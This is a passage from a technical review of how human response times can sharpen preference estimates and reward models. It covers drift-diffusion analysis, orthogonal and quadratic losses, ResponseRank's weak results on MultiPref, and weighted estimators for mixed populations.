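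A tenfold increase in decision time raises the chance of near-indifference only from 15% to 34%. Ana would have to take about 7.2 units, or 29 seconds in the example, for the chance to reach 50%. Even someone who is exactly indifferent takes that long less than once in 5,000 answers. So in this model, with this prior, an analyst can almost never conclude from one answer that a person is more likely than not to be near-indifferent.

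The conclusion also depends on the barrier. If Ana's barrier is 0.5 instead of 1, her choice after 0.3 units leaves the chance of near-indifference at 20% instead of lowering it to 15%.

### Information in each answer

With many answers, the prior matters less, and the standard error of the best estimate of v after n answers is about 1/√(n × information), where *information* measures how precisely each answer determines v. The information is a² times the variance of c for a choice alone, and the mean decision time for a choice with its time. The table again uses a barrier of 1.

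| Drift v | Choice alone | Choice and time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.33 | 34 |

At exact indifference, recording the time adds nothing to the precision of the estimate. It adds 3% at a drift of 0.2, and at a drift of 3 one timed answer gives as much information as 34 untimed ones. The time enters the likelihood through the term v²t/2, which barely changes when the drift v moves slightly away from zero. This is consistent with the previous table, because information describes how well answers separate neighbouring values, such as 0 and 0.1. The time can still help to separate 0 from 2, as it did for Ana.

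The information in a timed answer equals its mean decision time, so each unit of decision time provides the same amount of information whether the pair is close or clear. Without response times, a unit of decision time spent on pairs with a drift of 3 provides only 3% as much information as a unit spent on pairs at indifference. Investigators therefore have much less reason to look for close pairs when they record response times than when they ignore them.

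### Choosing the next question

This matters in a *bandit problem*, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses what to try and learns only from the results. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Shen Li and colleagues studied a version where the algorithm chooses which questions to ask, has a fixed budget of a person's time and must name that person's favourite option at the end. In each phase, the algorithm asks about some pairs, estimates the utilities and drops the options that look worst.

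To learn from pairs that share features, they assume utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. For each pair, they estimate v/a by dividing the sum of the choices by the sum of the decision times. They then run an ordinary linear regression of these ratios on the feature differences.

They first tested the estimate on simulated choosers who answered 50 questions each, gradually strengthening the choosers' preferences. Without response times, the algorithm found the favourite more often at first, because the options were further apart, then less often, because nearly every answer had become predictable. Asking mainly about close pairs helped at moderate strengths, but the algorithm used the true preferences to identify them. The version with response times did better than either, especially when preferences were strong, though the times made little difference when preferences were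 weak.

Li and colleagues then used three existing datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, then ran the algorithm on a simulated chooser with that participant's fitted preferences, barrier and non-decision time. Using response times consistently lowered the chance of naming the wrong favourite. Asking mainly about close pairs was now worse than spreading the questions evenly, because the algorithm had to estimate which pairs were close, and close pairs used more of the time budget.

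The settings come from real people, but the simulated answers follow the model exactly. The results therefore estimate how much response times would help if people decided as the model describes, without showing that they do.

#### Cautious choosers

The ratio of choices to times estimates v/a, while the Bradley-Terry model estimates 2av. Either estimate can rank one person's options, because a is the same for all of them, but the two err in opposite directions when comparing people. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a drift v of 0.5, but Ben is more cautious, so his barrier a is 2 and hers is 1. The Bradley-Terry model makes Ben's preference look twice as strong as Ana's because his choices are more consistent, while the ratio makes it look half as strong (0.25 against 0.5) because he is slower.

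Multiplying the two estimates cancels the barrier, since (v/a) × (2av) = 2v². With enough answers to the same pair, the analyst can halve this product and take the square root to get the drift, which is 0.5 for both Ana and Ben. Li and colleagues tested an earlier estimator based on this identity and found that it performed well less consistently than the plain ratio. The ratio suits a task that only requires ranking one person's options.

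### From repeated pairs to reward models

The regression on ratios needs several answers to each pair. With one answer per pair, as in most reward-model data, each ratio is c/t, which averages 1.7 when the drift is 1 and 4.0 when it is 3. Developers of reward models also usually collect comparisons in advance instead of choosing each question based on the last answer, and the reward model is usually a neural network, not a weighted sum.

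Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis address this setting in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. With a barrier of 1, the average choice for a pair equals its utility difference times its mean decision time. If m is a prediction of that mean time, an obvious way to train the reward model is to look for utility differences d that make

(c − d × m)²

as small as possible on average. The trouble is that any error in m passes straight into d. If m is 20% too high, d comes out 17% too low. And m is hard to predict, because it depends on d in a complicated way.

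Their remedy is an *orthogonal loss*, which is designed so that small errors in the preliminary estimates nearly cancel:

(c − (t − m) × d₀ − d × m)².

Here d₀ is a rough first estimate of the utility difference. The procedure has two stages:

1. Fit a reward model to the choices alone in the usual way, which gives d₀. Predict the mean time m, either with a second model trained on the recorded times or by putting d₀ into the drift-diffusion formula.
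2. Fit the reward model again by minimizing the orthogonal loss, with d₀ and m held fixed.

To see why the errors cancel, suppose the true difference is 2 and the mean decision time is 0.48. The first stage estimates the difference as 1.5 and overestimates the time by 20%. The new term (t − m) × d₀ corrects most of the error caused by the wrong m, and the second stage gives 1.92. Its 4% error is the product of the two first-stage errors, 25% for the difference and 17% for the time (as a share of the estimated time). If either first-stage estimate is correct, the error in the other doesn't affect the result.

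The simplest theoretical guarantee applies when the two stages use different halves of the data, so that chance errors in the first don't carry over into the second. For weighted-sum rewards, Sawarni and colleagues show that the error variance grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards in a choice-only model, while with the orthogonal loss it grows only polynomially. The information table shows the same pattern.

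#### A test on images

For their most realistic test, they used Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images made from text prompts. They treated the scores from PickScore, an image reward model, as the true utilities. They simulated each choice and its decision time from the difference between two images' scores, then trained a four-layer network to recover the scores. Training with the orthogonal loss gave a clearly lower error than training with the simpler loss or on choices alone. The network trained with the orthogonal loss also lost less utility when it picked between new pairs of images.

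As in the bandit tests, the drift-diffusion model had generated the response times, so an advantage was to be expected. The experiment does show that a neural network can use that advantage with one answer per pair.

Another of their simulations, with 2,000 pairs and eleven barrier heights, separates the benefit of the times from that of the correction.

| Barrier | Squared error: choices only | Simple loss with times | Orthogonal loss | Regret: choices only | Simple loss with times | Orthogonal loss |
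|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

*Regret* is the utility lost by following the fitted model instead of the true one when choosing between new options. Most of the reduction in regret comes from using response times at all, and at two of the eleven barriers the simple loss did slightly better than the corrected one. The correction mainly improves the estimated sizes of the utility differences, which matter when a system has to weigh a strong preference against a risk.

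### A general quadratic loss

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, found a loss that needs no preliminary estimates. For a predicted ratio g, it is

t × g²/2 − c × g.

For a single answer, this is smallest at g = c/t. Averaged over many answers, it is smallest when g equals the average choice divided by the average time, which is v/a in the drift-diffusion model. Each pair can be asked just once, because one model predicts g for every pair and slow answers automatically count for more.

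With g = v/a, the loss also equals the negative logarithm of exp(acv − v²t/2), divided by a². Minimizing it therefore maximizes the joint likelihood of the choices and times. If the model is right, no regular estimator is more precise in large samples.

Suppose utility depends on one feature, with a weight of 3. Half of the pairs differ by 0.2 on that feature and half by 1, so the drifts are 0.6 and 3. With a barrier of 1, the large-sample formulas give the number of answers each method needs for the same precision.

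| Method | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Joint likelihood, or general quadratic loss | 100 |
| Regression on ratios, many answers per pair | 104 |
| Orthogonal loss | 119 |
| Choices alone | 959 |

The three methods that use response times differ much less from one another than from the method that uses choices alone. The gap with choices alone comes almost entirely from the clear pairs.

Echenique and colleagues also tested their loss on human response times from an experiment in which people chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. They fitted each person's preferences to 100 choices and predicted another 40. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, and the model with response times predicted better than one trained on choices alone. It also estimated that people were more patient, so adding response times changed the estimated preferences as well as their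 precision.

They also report that 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. In the basic drift-diffusion model, only about 80% of times should fall in that range, so the predicted spread was probably too wide.

#### When the ratio misleads

The loss doesn't require the times to follow the drift-diffusion distribution, and Echenique and colleagues extend it to random starting points and to models in which the options race each other. But the ratio still needs an interpretation. In the earlier example, a person's drift was 2 on half of the occasions and 0 on the rest. The ratio is 0.65, below the average drift of 1, because the occasions without drift take longer and so get more weight. The choices alone give 0.53, so using the times reduces the bias here but doesn't remove it.

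Arbitrary picks distort the estimate more. Suppose Ana sees no difference between summaries A and B and clicks in 0.1 units of time, choosing the one on the left 60% of the time. If A is always on the left, her average choice (1 for A, −1 for B) is 0.2. Dividing that by 0.1 gives a drift of 2, a strong preference for A, whereas the choices alone give a drift of 0.2. The estimate is larger because a fast answer counts as evidence of a clear preference under the likelihood. Randomizing the positions would bring her average choice back to zero, but a single answer would still give a drift of 10 or −10.

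An interruption has the opposite effect. If Ben chooses A twenty times in a total of 10 units, the estimate is 2. If he answers the telephone during one of these choices, adding 50 units to the total, the estimate falls to 0.33. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in part of their theory because their proofs need bounded values. With real annotators, a cap also limits the effect of interruptions like Ben's.

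*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the ratio to adapt a model to new people. The model receives a few of a person's answers in its input and must predict that person's preferences without further training. According to the paper's theory, choices alone are not enough for this to work for every unseen set of preferences, but adding response times makes it possible because the ratio is proportional to the preference weights however large they are. The argument assumes several annotators with the same preferences, so that their responses can be averaged.

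### Other ways to add the clock

All of these methods let one equation determine how choices and times depend on the utility difference. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, give each its own equation. The choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula. In one version of their model, the response time follows an exponential distribution with

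mean time = exp(−b₁ × |d| − b₂),

where the analyst estimates b₁ and b₂ from the data. Utilities run from 0 to 1. If b₁ is 2, for example, a pair with a difference of 0.5 takes 37% as long on average as a pair with no difference.

This is a regression of time on preference strength, and it is more flexible than the drift-diffusion model in one useful respect. If someone's times have nothing to do with closeness, b₁ can come out near zero, and the times then have little influence on the estimated utilities. The drift-diffusion likelihood has no equivalent setting, so the times would still be treated as evidence of preference. However, the regression needs more answers, because it has to estimate from the data what the drift-diffusion model assumes.

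Jiang and colleagues combine the two equations by multiplying their likelihoods, which assumes that choice and time are independent once the utilities are fixed. The basic drift-diffusion model also implies this independence, since its fast and slow answers to a pair favour A equally often. A barrier that falls over time would break the assumption. Their choice of an exponential distribution for response time is less natural, because its most likely values are close to zero, which is too fast for anyone to read two offers. They also consider gamma and Poisson distributions.

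They tried the method on 30 people choosing between mobile phone contracts and used an eye tracker to record how long each person looked at each feature of a contract. They report that models with this extra information matched people's preferences better. The experiment is modest support for response time in particular, because it had few participants and used two kinds of extra information.

The shape of the utility function is a further difficulty. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that assumes only that similar options tend to have similar utilities, and it gives an uncertainty for each estimate. If the barrier and non-decision time were known, it would be easy to combine with timed answers, because each answer acts as a measurement with a normal error. When they are unknown, the factor k(t) no longer drops out, and the analyst has to deal with the infinite series.

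*Response Time Improves Choice Prediction and Function Estimation for Gaussian Process Models* (Shvartsman, Letham and Keeley, 2023) replaced the awkward likelihood with an approximation built from three-parameter skewed distributions, which is differentiable and therefore quick to fit. The published version, *Response Time Improves Gaussian Process Models for Perception and Preferences* (Shvartsman, Letham and colleagues, 2024), adds a second approach that stacks one Gaussian process on another. On three real datasets covering perception and preference, the models with response times estimated the underlying values and predicted unseen choices better than the alternatives. Together with the results on delayed rewards, this is the better evidence from these years that timing helps in practice, because the response times came from people rather than simulations.

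### Errors in the non-decision time

So far the decision time has been known. In practice the analyst records the response time and subtracts an assumed non-decision time. If the assumption is too low by δ, every decision time is too long by δ, and the ratio becomes

average choice/(mean decision time + δ).

The table shows the effect with a barrier of 1. In the example where an indifferent person decides in 4 seconds, the first error is 1.2 seconds and the second is 0.4 seconds.

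| True drift | Estimate if 0.3 units of non-decision time remain | Estimate if the analyst subtracts 0.1 units too much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 6.67 |

Estimates of strong preferences are affected most, because their decision times are short and a fixed error is a large part of them. Response times were expected to improve these same estimates the most. The estimates stay in the right order, however, which probably explains why Li and colleagues found that leaving the non-decision time in the data made hardly any difference to their algorithm. It only had to find the best option, and each simulated chooser had the same non-decision time for every pair.

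Sawarni and colleagues make a stronger claim for the orthogonal loss, that a small error in the assumed non-decision time has only a higher-order effect on the estimated rewards. Halving that error would then much more than halve the resulting error in the rewards. This doesn't seem to follow. The loss protects against a wrong prediction m of the mean time when the recorded times are right. If all the recorded times are too long by δ and the analyst trains the prediction on them, m is also too long by δ and t − m is unchanged. The best-fitting d is then exactly the ratio above, with the same errors as in the table.

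The problem is worse if the analyst calculates m from the choices with the drift-diffusion formula, because the prediction then doesn't match the recorded times. With a correct first estimate and 0.3 units of leftover non-decision time, the second stage estimates a true difference of 3 as about 0.3, and gets the sign wrong when the true difference is 4.

When the non-decision time varies between pairs, any of these methods can put preference strengths in the wrong order. Suppose the drift is 2 for a pair of long summaries and 1 for a pair of short ones, and the analyst's correction leaves 4 seconds of reading in the times for the long pair and 0.4 seconds in those for the short pair. The estimates are then 0.65 and 0.88, so the weaker preference looks stronger. A correction for text length that is accurate to within a few seconds would ordinarily be good, but here the remaining error is as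 large as the decision time. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to rely on the order of response times among similar comparisons instead of their exact length, partly for this kind of reason.

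## 2025 to 2026: tests on annotators and on mixed populations

ResponseRank makes a weaker assumption than the drift-diffusion methods. It assumes only that when one annotator answers two similar comparisons, the faster answer usually reflects the stronger preference, regardless of how much faster it is. The analyst doesn't have to estimate a barrier or non-decision time, and an interruption can at worst move one answer to the end of a ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated annotators and then on recorded response times from real annotators.

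### Ranking comparisons by speed

The method has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons so that times within a group are comparable, usually by annotator and sometimes also by text length.
2. Sort each group from the fastest answer to the slowest.
3. Add an anchor with a score of zero to the end of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings likely.

The score of a comparison, s, is the utility that the reward model gives the chosen option minus the utility it gives the rejected one. The likelihood comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking from the top. At each step, the chance that an item comes next is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the items still unranked. If Ana answers three comparisons, with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ from fastest to slowest, the likelihood of her ranking is

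exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1) × exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1) × exp(s₃)/(exp(s₃) + 1).

Each 1 is exp(0), the anchor's term. The anchor keeps the scores positive. A negative score would mean the model rates the option Ana rejected above the one she chose. The last factor is the Bradley-Terry probability of Ana's slowest choice. When a group contains only one comparison, this is the only factor, so the method reduces to Bradley-Terry. Developers can therefore mix timed and untimed answers in one dataset.

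Suppose one reward model gives Ana's three comparisons scores of 2, 1 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5, 1 and 2. Both models agree with all her choices and have a Bradley-Terry likelihood of 0.40. The ranking likelihood is 0.18 for the first model but 0.03 for the second, because the second assigns the weakest preference to her fastest answer.

Unlike the regression by Jiang and colleagues, which can learn to ignore uninformative times, ResponseRank has no setting for how informative the times are. Under its ranking likelihood, one comparison ranks above another with a probability equal to the logistic function of the difference in their scores. With a barrier of 1, a pair with a drift of 2 has a Bradley-Terry score of 4 and a pair at exact indifference has a score of 0, so the clear pair should rank higher 98% of the time. In the drift-diffusion model, people answer the clear pair faster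 only about 73% of the time. ResponseRank therefore relies too heavily on the order of the times, even if people decide exactly as the drift-diffusion model describes.

#### Simulated annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues generated answers in three ways and trained a small network on 50 pairs at a time. They divided the pairs among five simulated annotators and multiplied each annotator's response times by a random factor, so that some annotators were much slower than others. The middle columns of the table show the correlation between the true and learned preference strengths. The last two columns show the share of new choices that each model predicted correctly.

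| How the simulation produced the answers | Correlation: Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, shuffled times | Accuracy: Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in choices or times | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry choices, separately generated times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

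ResponseRank matched the accuracy of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. The reduction was smallest on the drift-diffusion data, where the order of response times is the least reliable guide to preference strength.

Grouping by annotator was essential. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all the answers together, the correlations fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, below those of the model that ignored the times. Shuffling the times lowered the correlations further. Training ResponseRank on uninformative times will therefore probably produce a worse reward model than ignoring the times.

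### Real annotators

Kaufmann and colleagues then used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of responses written by language models. It contains 10,461 pairs with four annotations each, and records how long each annotation took. For training, the researchers kept one randomly chosen annotation per pair and dropped the ties. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model as the reward model and repeated the whole procedure 30 times.

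They grouped the comparisons by annotator and by eight ranges of text length before ranking them by response time. They ranked only two comparisons at a time, because short rankings had proved less sensitive to noise. They also tried measuring preference strength by whether annotators had called each preference slight or clear, and by how much the four annotations of a pair agreed. The table gives the average scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models whose prompts differ from those in the training data.

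| What determined the ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Random numbers | 47.7 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6 |

Response times were no more useful than random numbers, and using them lowered the score by 5.4 points. On held-out MultiPref answers, the time-based model did slightly better than Bradley-Terry (72.4% against 70.9%). But random rankings gave 72.2%, so the gain came from the ranking procedure, not the times.

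Using agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points and let the method match the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, so a developer would need about 2.8 times as many annotations in total to match that score. The extra annotations alone don't explain the gain. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave the Bradley-Terry model the agreement scores as target probabilities, it improved by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

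#### Why the times failed

Kaufmann and colleagues had no direct measure of preference strength, so they compared response times with agreement. They calculated the correlation within each annotator's answers, and the median was −0.08. Faster answers tended to fall on pairs with more agreement, but choosing the faster of two answers would identify the pair with more agreement only about 53% of the time. When they also grouped answers by text length, the correlation was −0.05.

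The correlation between response time and text length was much stronger, at 0.47. Agreement was also slightly lower for longer texts, so part of the already weak relation between time and agreement came from length. This is why correcting for length made the times less informative.

Variation in reading time can hide the preference signal in response times, even when reading time is unrelated to preference. Suppose a person takes 4 seconds on average to decide when indifferent and 1.9 seconds when they have a clear preference, with a drift of 2. Without other delays, the clear pair gets the faster answer 73% of the time. If reading and other work add the same average time to both pairs, but with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the figure drops to 52%.

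Kaufmann and colleagues favour the explanation that MultiPref's recorded times cover more than the choice itself. Annotators also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, said how strong their preference was, and gave reasons. Someone with a clear preference may even have more reasons to write down, which would lengthen the times for strong preferences. Times from forced choices with nothing else to fill in might therefore be more informative, but MultiPref can't be used to test this.

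Careless answers could also have contributed, because ResponseRank treats a quick click as a strong preference. Without grouping, the time-based model did worse than random rankings on the held-out MultiPref answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that some annotators may have been both fast and unreliable, so ranking everyone together placed their poor answers among the strongest preferences.

Agreement among four people is also a coarse measure of how strongly one of them feels. This alone would lower its correlation with response time, even if response time were a good measure of strength. But the RewardBench 2 test doesn't use agreement to judge the time-based model, and response times failed there too.

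### What a response time shows about the gap

In perceptual comparisons, the investigator knows the true size of the difference, people have little to read, and nobody asks them for reasons. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examined a dataset of such comparisons and found that response times gave information about the size of the difference that single choices did not.

The result for choices fits the earlier calculation for a single answer, in which an untimed choice left the chance of near-indifference unchanged.

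Even under ideal conditions, one response time is a weak signal of the preference gap. Suppose the drift in a drift-diffusion model is equally likely to be 0 or 2, with a known barrier of 1. A clean decision time then gives about 0.14 bits of information about which drift is correct, roughly as much as a hint that is right 72% of the time. Settling a yes-or-no question with even odds takes one bit, so it would take at least seven such answers to determine the drift.

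#### Close or hidden

Xing's main concern is a difficulty that is unlikely to arise with simple shapes. Two summaries may be hard to compare because they are about equally good, or because one contains a serious error that most readers miss. Xing writes the log-odds of choosing A as

η + β × d,

where d is the utility difference the person would see after considering everything relevant, β measures how much attention reaches it, and η is a default leaning towards one side. With no default leaning, a pair with d = 0.1 and β = 1 gives the same 52% share for A as a pair with d = 2 and β = 0.05. Only the first is a close pair.

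Response times don't distinguish near-indifference from inattention in the drift-diffusion model. If attention scales the evidence, the drift is β × d, which is equally small for both pairs, so the answers are equally slow and inconsistent. A better check is to change what the annotators notice. If an investigator points out the disputed sentence and the share choosing A rises to 90%, the original answers did not come from near-indifference.

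Uneven attention can also put the options in the wrong order. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and 100 people compare each pair. A beats B by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 80 to 20. A beats C by only 55 to 45, because their difference is hard to see. The majority is right in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A, because it ranks options by total wins when all pairs have the same number of comparisons, and B has 125 wins to A's 110. Xing proves that this can happen, and also finds signs of the underlying problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The votes contained cycles beyond what chance would explain, and no single set of scores can reproduce these cycles.

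### Indifferent or divided

The agreement score that improved the reward model is zero when two annotators clearly prefer A and two clearly prefer B, but it is also zero when all four report a tie. An even split in pooled data can mean either that everyone is near-indifferent or that two groups strongly disagree.

The drift-diffusion model predicts very different response times for a group in which everyone has a drift of 0 and a group in which half have a drift of 3 and half have a drift of −3. The table compares the two groups, with a barrier of 1 throughout.

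| | Everyone indifferent | Two opposed camps |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 50% | 50% |
| Average drift | 0 | 0 |
| Mean decision time | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Answers that change when the same person answers again | 50% | 0.5% |

If the barrier is known and the decision times are clean, ten people are enough to tell these groups apart. The mean of ten decision times would be about 1.00 ± 0.26 in the indifferent group and 0.33 ± 0.06 in the divided one.

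An unknown barrier makes it harder to tell an indifferent group from a divided one, because an indifferent group in a hurry can answer just as fast. With a barrier of 0.58, indifferent people also take 0.33 units on average. The analyst then has to use the shape of the response-time distribution, which requires more answers. Careless clicks can also produce a fast, even split.

Reading time matters here too. In the earlier example with seconds, the two groups differ by 2.7 seconds on average. If reading adds a standard deviation of 30 seconds, separating two such pairs by two standard errors takes about 1,000 people per pair. The texts would also have to take equally long to read on average.

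Repeating the question works much better when the investigator can ask the same people again. The chance that ten indifferent people all give the same answer twice is about one in a thousand, while ten people from the two camps would do so about 95% of the time. Repetition also detects careless clicking, unless people always click on the same side. But it requires a record of who gave which answer, and many preference datasets don't have one.

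### Averaging over anonymous people

Developers usually train one reward model for everyone, so they may care more about the average preference than about who disagrees. An estimate based on choices alone can get the direction of that average wrong. Suppose 60% of people have a drift of 1 towards A and 40% have a drift of 3 towards B. The average drift is −0.6, in favour of B, but 53% of the answers are A.

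In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate this average when each anonymous person answers only once. They assume that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same barrier but their own drift.

One person's average choice, counting A as 1 and B as −1, is tanh(av). It levels off as preferences get stronger, so with a barrier of 1, a drift of 3 counts only 1.3 times as much as a drift of 1. The new method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on its decision time:

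estimate = average of c × w(t).

Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weight that makes a person's average result equal their drift for every value of the drift. Averaging the results over people therefore gives the average drift. The exact weight is a ratio of two infinite series, but for fast answers it is close to a/t − 1/a.

| Decision time, barrier of 1 | Weight of the choice |
|---|---|
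| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

In the 60/40 example, the methods give these averages over many people:

| Method | Estimated average drift |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 0.06 |
| Average choice divided by average time | 0.10 |
| Weighted choices | −0.60 |

The general quadratic loss from 2025 estimates the quantity in the second row. That loss is efficient when people share the same preferences, but here it also ranks the options in the wrong order, because slower people have more influence on the average time. The count of who is ahead makes no assumption about the exact relation between strength and time. It would be inconclusive here, since B leads among the fast answers but A leads once all answers are counted. The weighted estimate can reach a conclusion because it assumes the whole drift-diffusion model.

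The weighted estimate can handle mixed populations, but it is less precise as a result. If everyone is indifferent, it needs about 3.2 times as many answers as the joint likelihood to reach the same precision. In the 60/40 example, it needs about 90 people to fall two standard errors below zero. Because it estimates only the average, it gives zero for both the indifferent group and the divided group in the earlier table.

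#### The barrier and the fastest answers

The weight depends on the barrier, which is usually unknown. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the very fastest answers. Evidence rarely reaches a distant barrier in a very short time, and for such short times the height of the barrier matters much more than the drift. They average exp(−λt) over all the answers, with λ large enough that slower answers contribute almost nothing. The simplest estimate is

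barrier ≈ −log(average of exp(−λt))/√(2λ).

The paper then combines the results at λ and 4λ to cancel most of the remaining error. With 5,000 answers from indifferent people, a true barrier of 1, and the paper's choice of λ, the simple formula gives 0.90 on average data and the corrected one gives 1.00.

The method relies on the fastest answers, so it is vulnerable to accidental clicks. If an indifferent person takes 4 seconds on average, and 1% of the 5,000 answers are accidental clicks after 0.2 seconds, the corrected estimate of the barrier falls to about 0.6 and most genuine answers get far too little weight.

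Non-decision time causes the opposite problem. If reading always adds the same delay, very fast answers disappear, and the estimated barrier grows without limit as λ increases. Echenique and colleagues give a version that uses three values of λ to estimate both the delay and the barrier, but it requires the delay to be the same for every person and every pair. They leave variable delays to future work. For long texts, they suggest adding a feature that changes the drift. But drift always favours one option, so such a feature cannot represent reading that slows the answer without favouring either text.

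Barriers that differ between people are harder still to deal with, because the simple estimate approaches the lowest barrier in the population. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a drift of 0.5, but Ana's barrier is 1 and Ben's is 2, and the analyst uses a barrier of 1 for both. Ana's answers then give an average estimate of 0.5, but Ben's give only about 0.06, because nearly all of his answers are slow enough to have almost no weight. The estimated average preference therefore mostly reflects the preferences of the least cautious people.

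Xing's perceptual data suggest that this could matter in practice. The share of correct choices rose with the gap up to six times as steeply for some people as for others. In the drift-diffusion model, differences in barriers or in how well people see would produce such variation. Echenique and colleagues recommend estimating separate barriers for observable groups, such as people who used different interfaces, but that doesn't help if each group mixes cautious and hasty people.

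The common barrier also allows the method to compare one person's preferences with another's. Echenique and colleagues argue that response times make a meaningful average possible because they measure the intensity of preferences. But they do this only if we also assume that everyone has the same barrier and the same noise. We cannot tell from choices and times alone whether Ben's unit of utility is the same size as Ana's.

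#### A test on delayed rewards

Echenique and colleagues first tested the method on simulated answers. As the sample grew, the Bradley-Terry estimate's error stopped shrinking, because more data doesn't remove the distortion from pooling different people's answers. The weighted estimate's error kept falling.

They then used real choices between a smaller amount of money today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. The dataset has 13,793 choices by 98 people. They drew random samples of up to 5,000 choices, ignored who had made them, and tried to recover the group's average preference.

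With two features, the amount of money and the delay, the average preference is a vector with two coordinates. Its length is hard to compare between methods because the barrier is unknown, so Echenique and colleagues compared only directions, which show how much delay counts relative to money. They measured the match with the target by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The weighted estimate reached about 0.998 (about 4 degrees from the target), and pooled Bradley-Terry reached about 0.993 to 0.994 (about 6 to 7 degrees). Bradley-Terry was already close, so the improvement was small, but it was consistent across nearly all sample sizes.

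Echenique and colleagues estimated the target by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and averaging the 98 results. Those fits measure drift multiplied by the barrier, so if barriers differ, cautious people count for more in the target and for less in the weighted estimate. The analysis also didn't remove non-decision time from the response times. The result is encouraging because the weighted estimate came closer to the target even though the real data probably violated the weighted estimate's assumptions. But people can read two amounts and a delay at a glance, unlike MultiPref's pairs of long responses.

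The method in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, from the same month, adapts to the people whose timed answers it receives, so it avoids averaging over people who disagree. In the example with two opposed camps, it could in principle predict A for one camp and B for the other, while a single reward model would score the options equally. But its theory needs several annotators with the same preferences, so an analyst must first know whose answers to group together.
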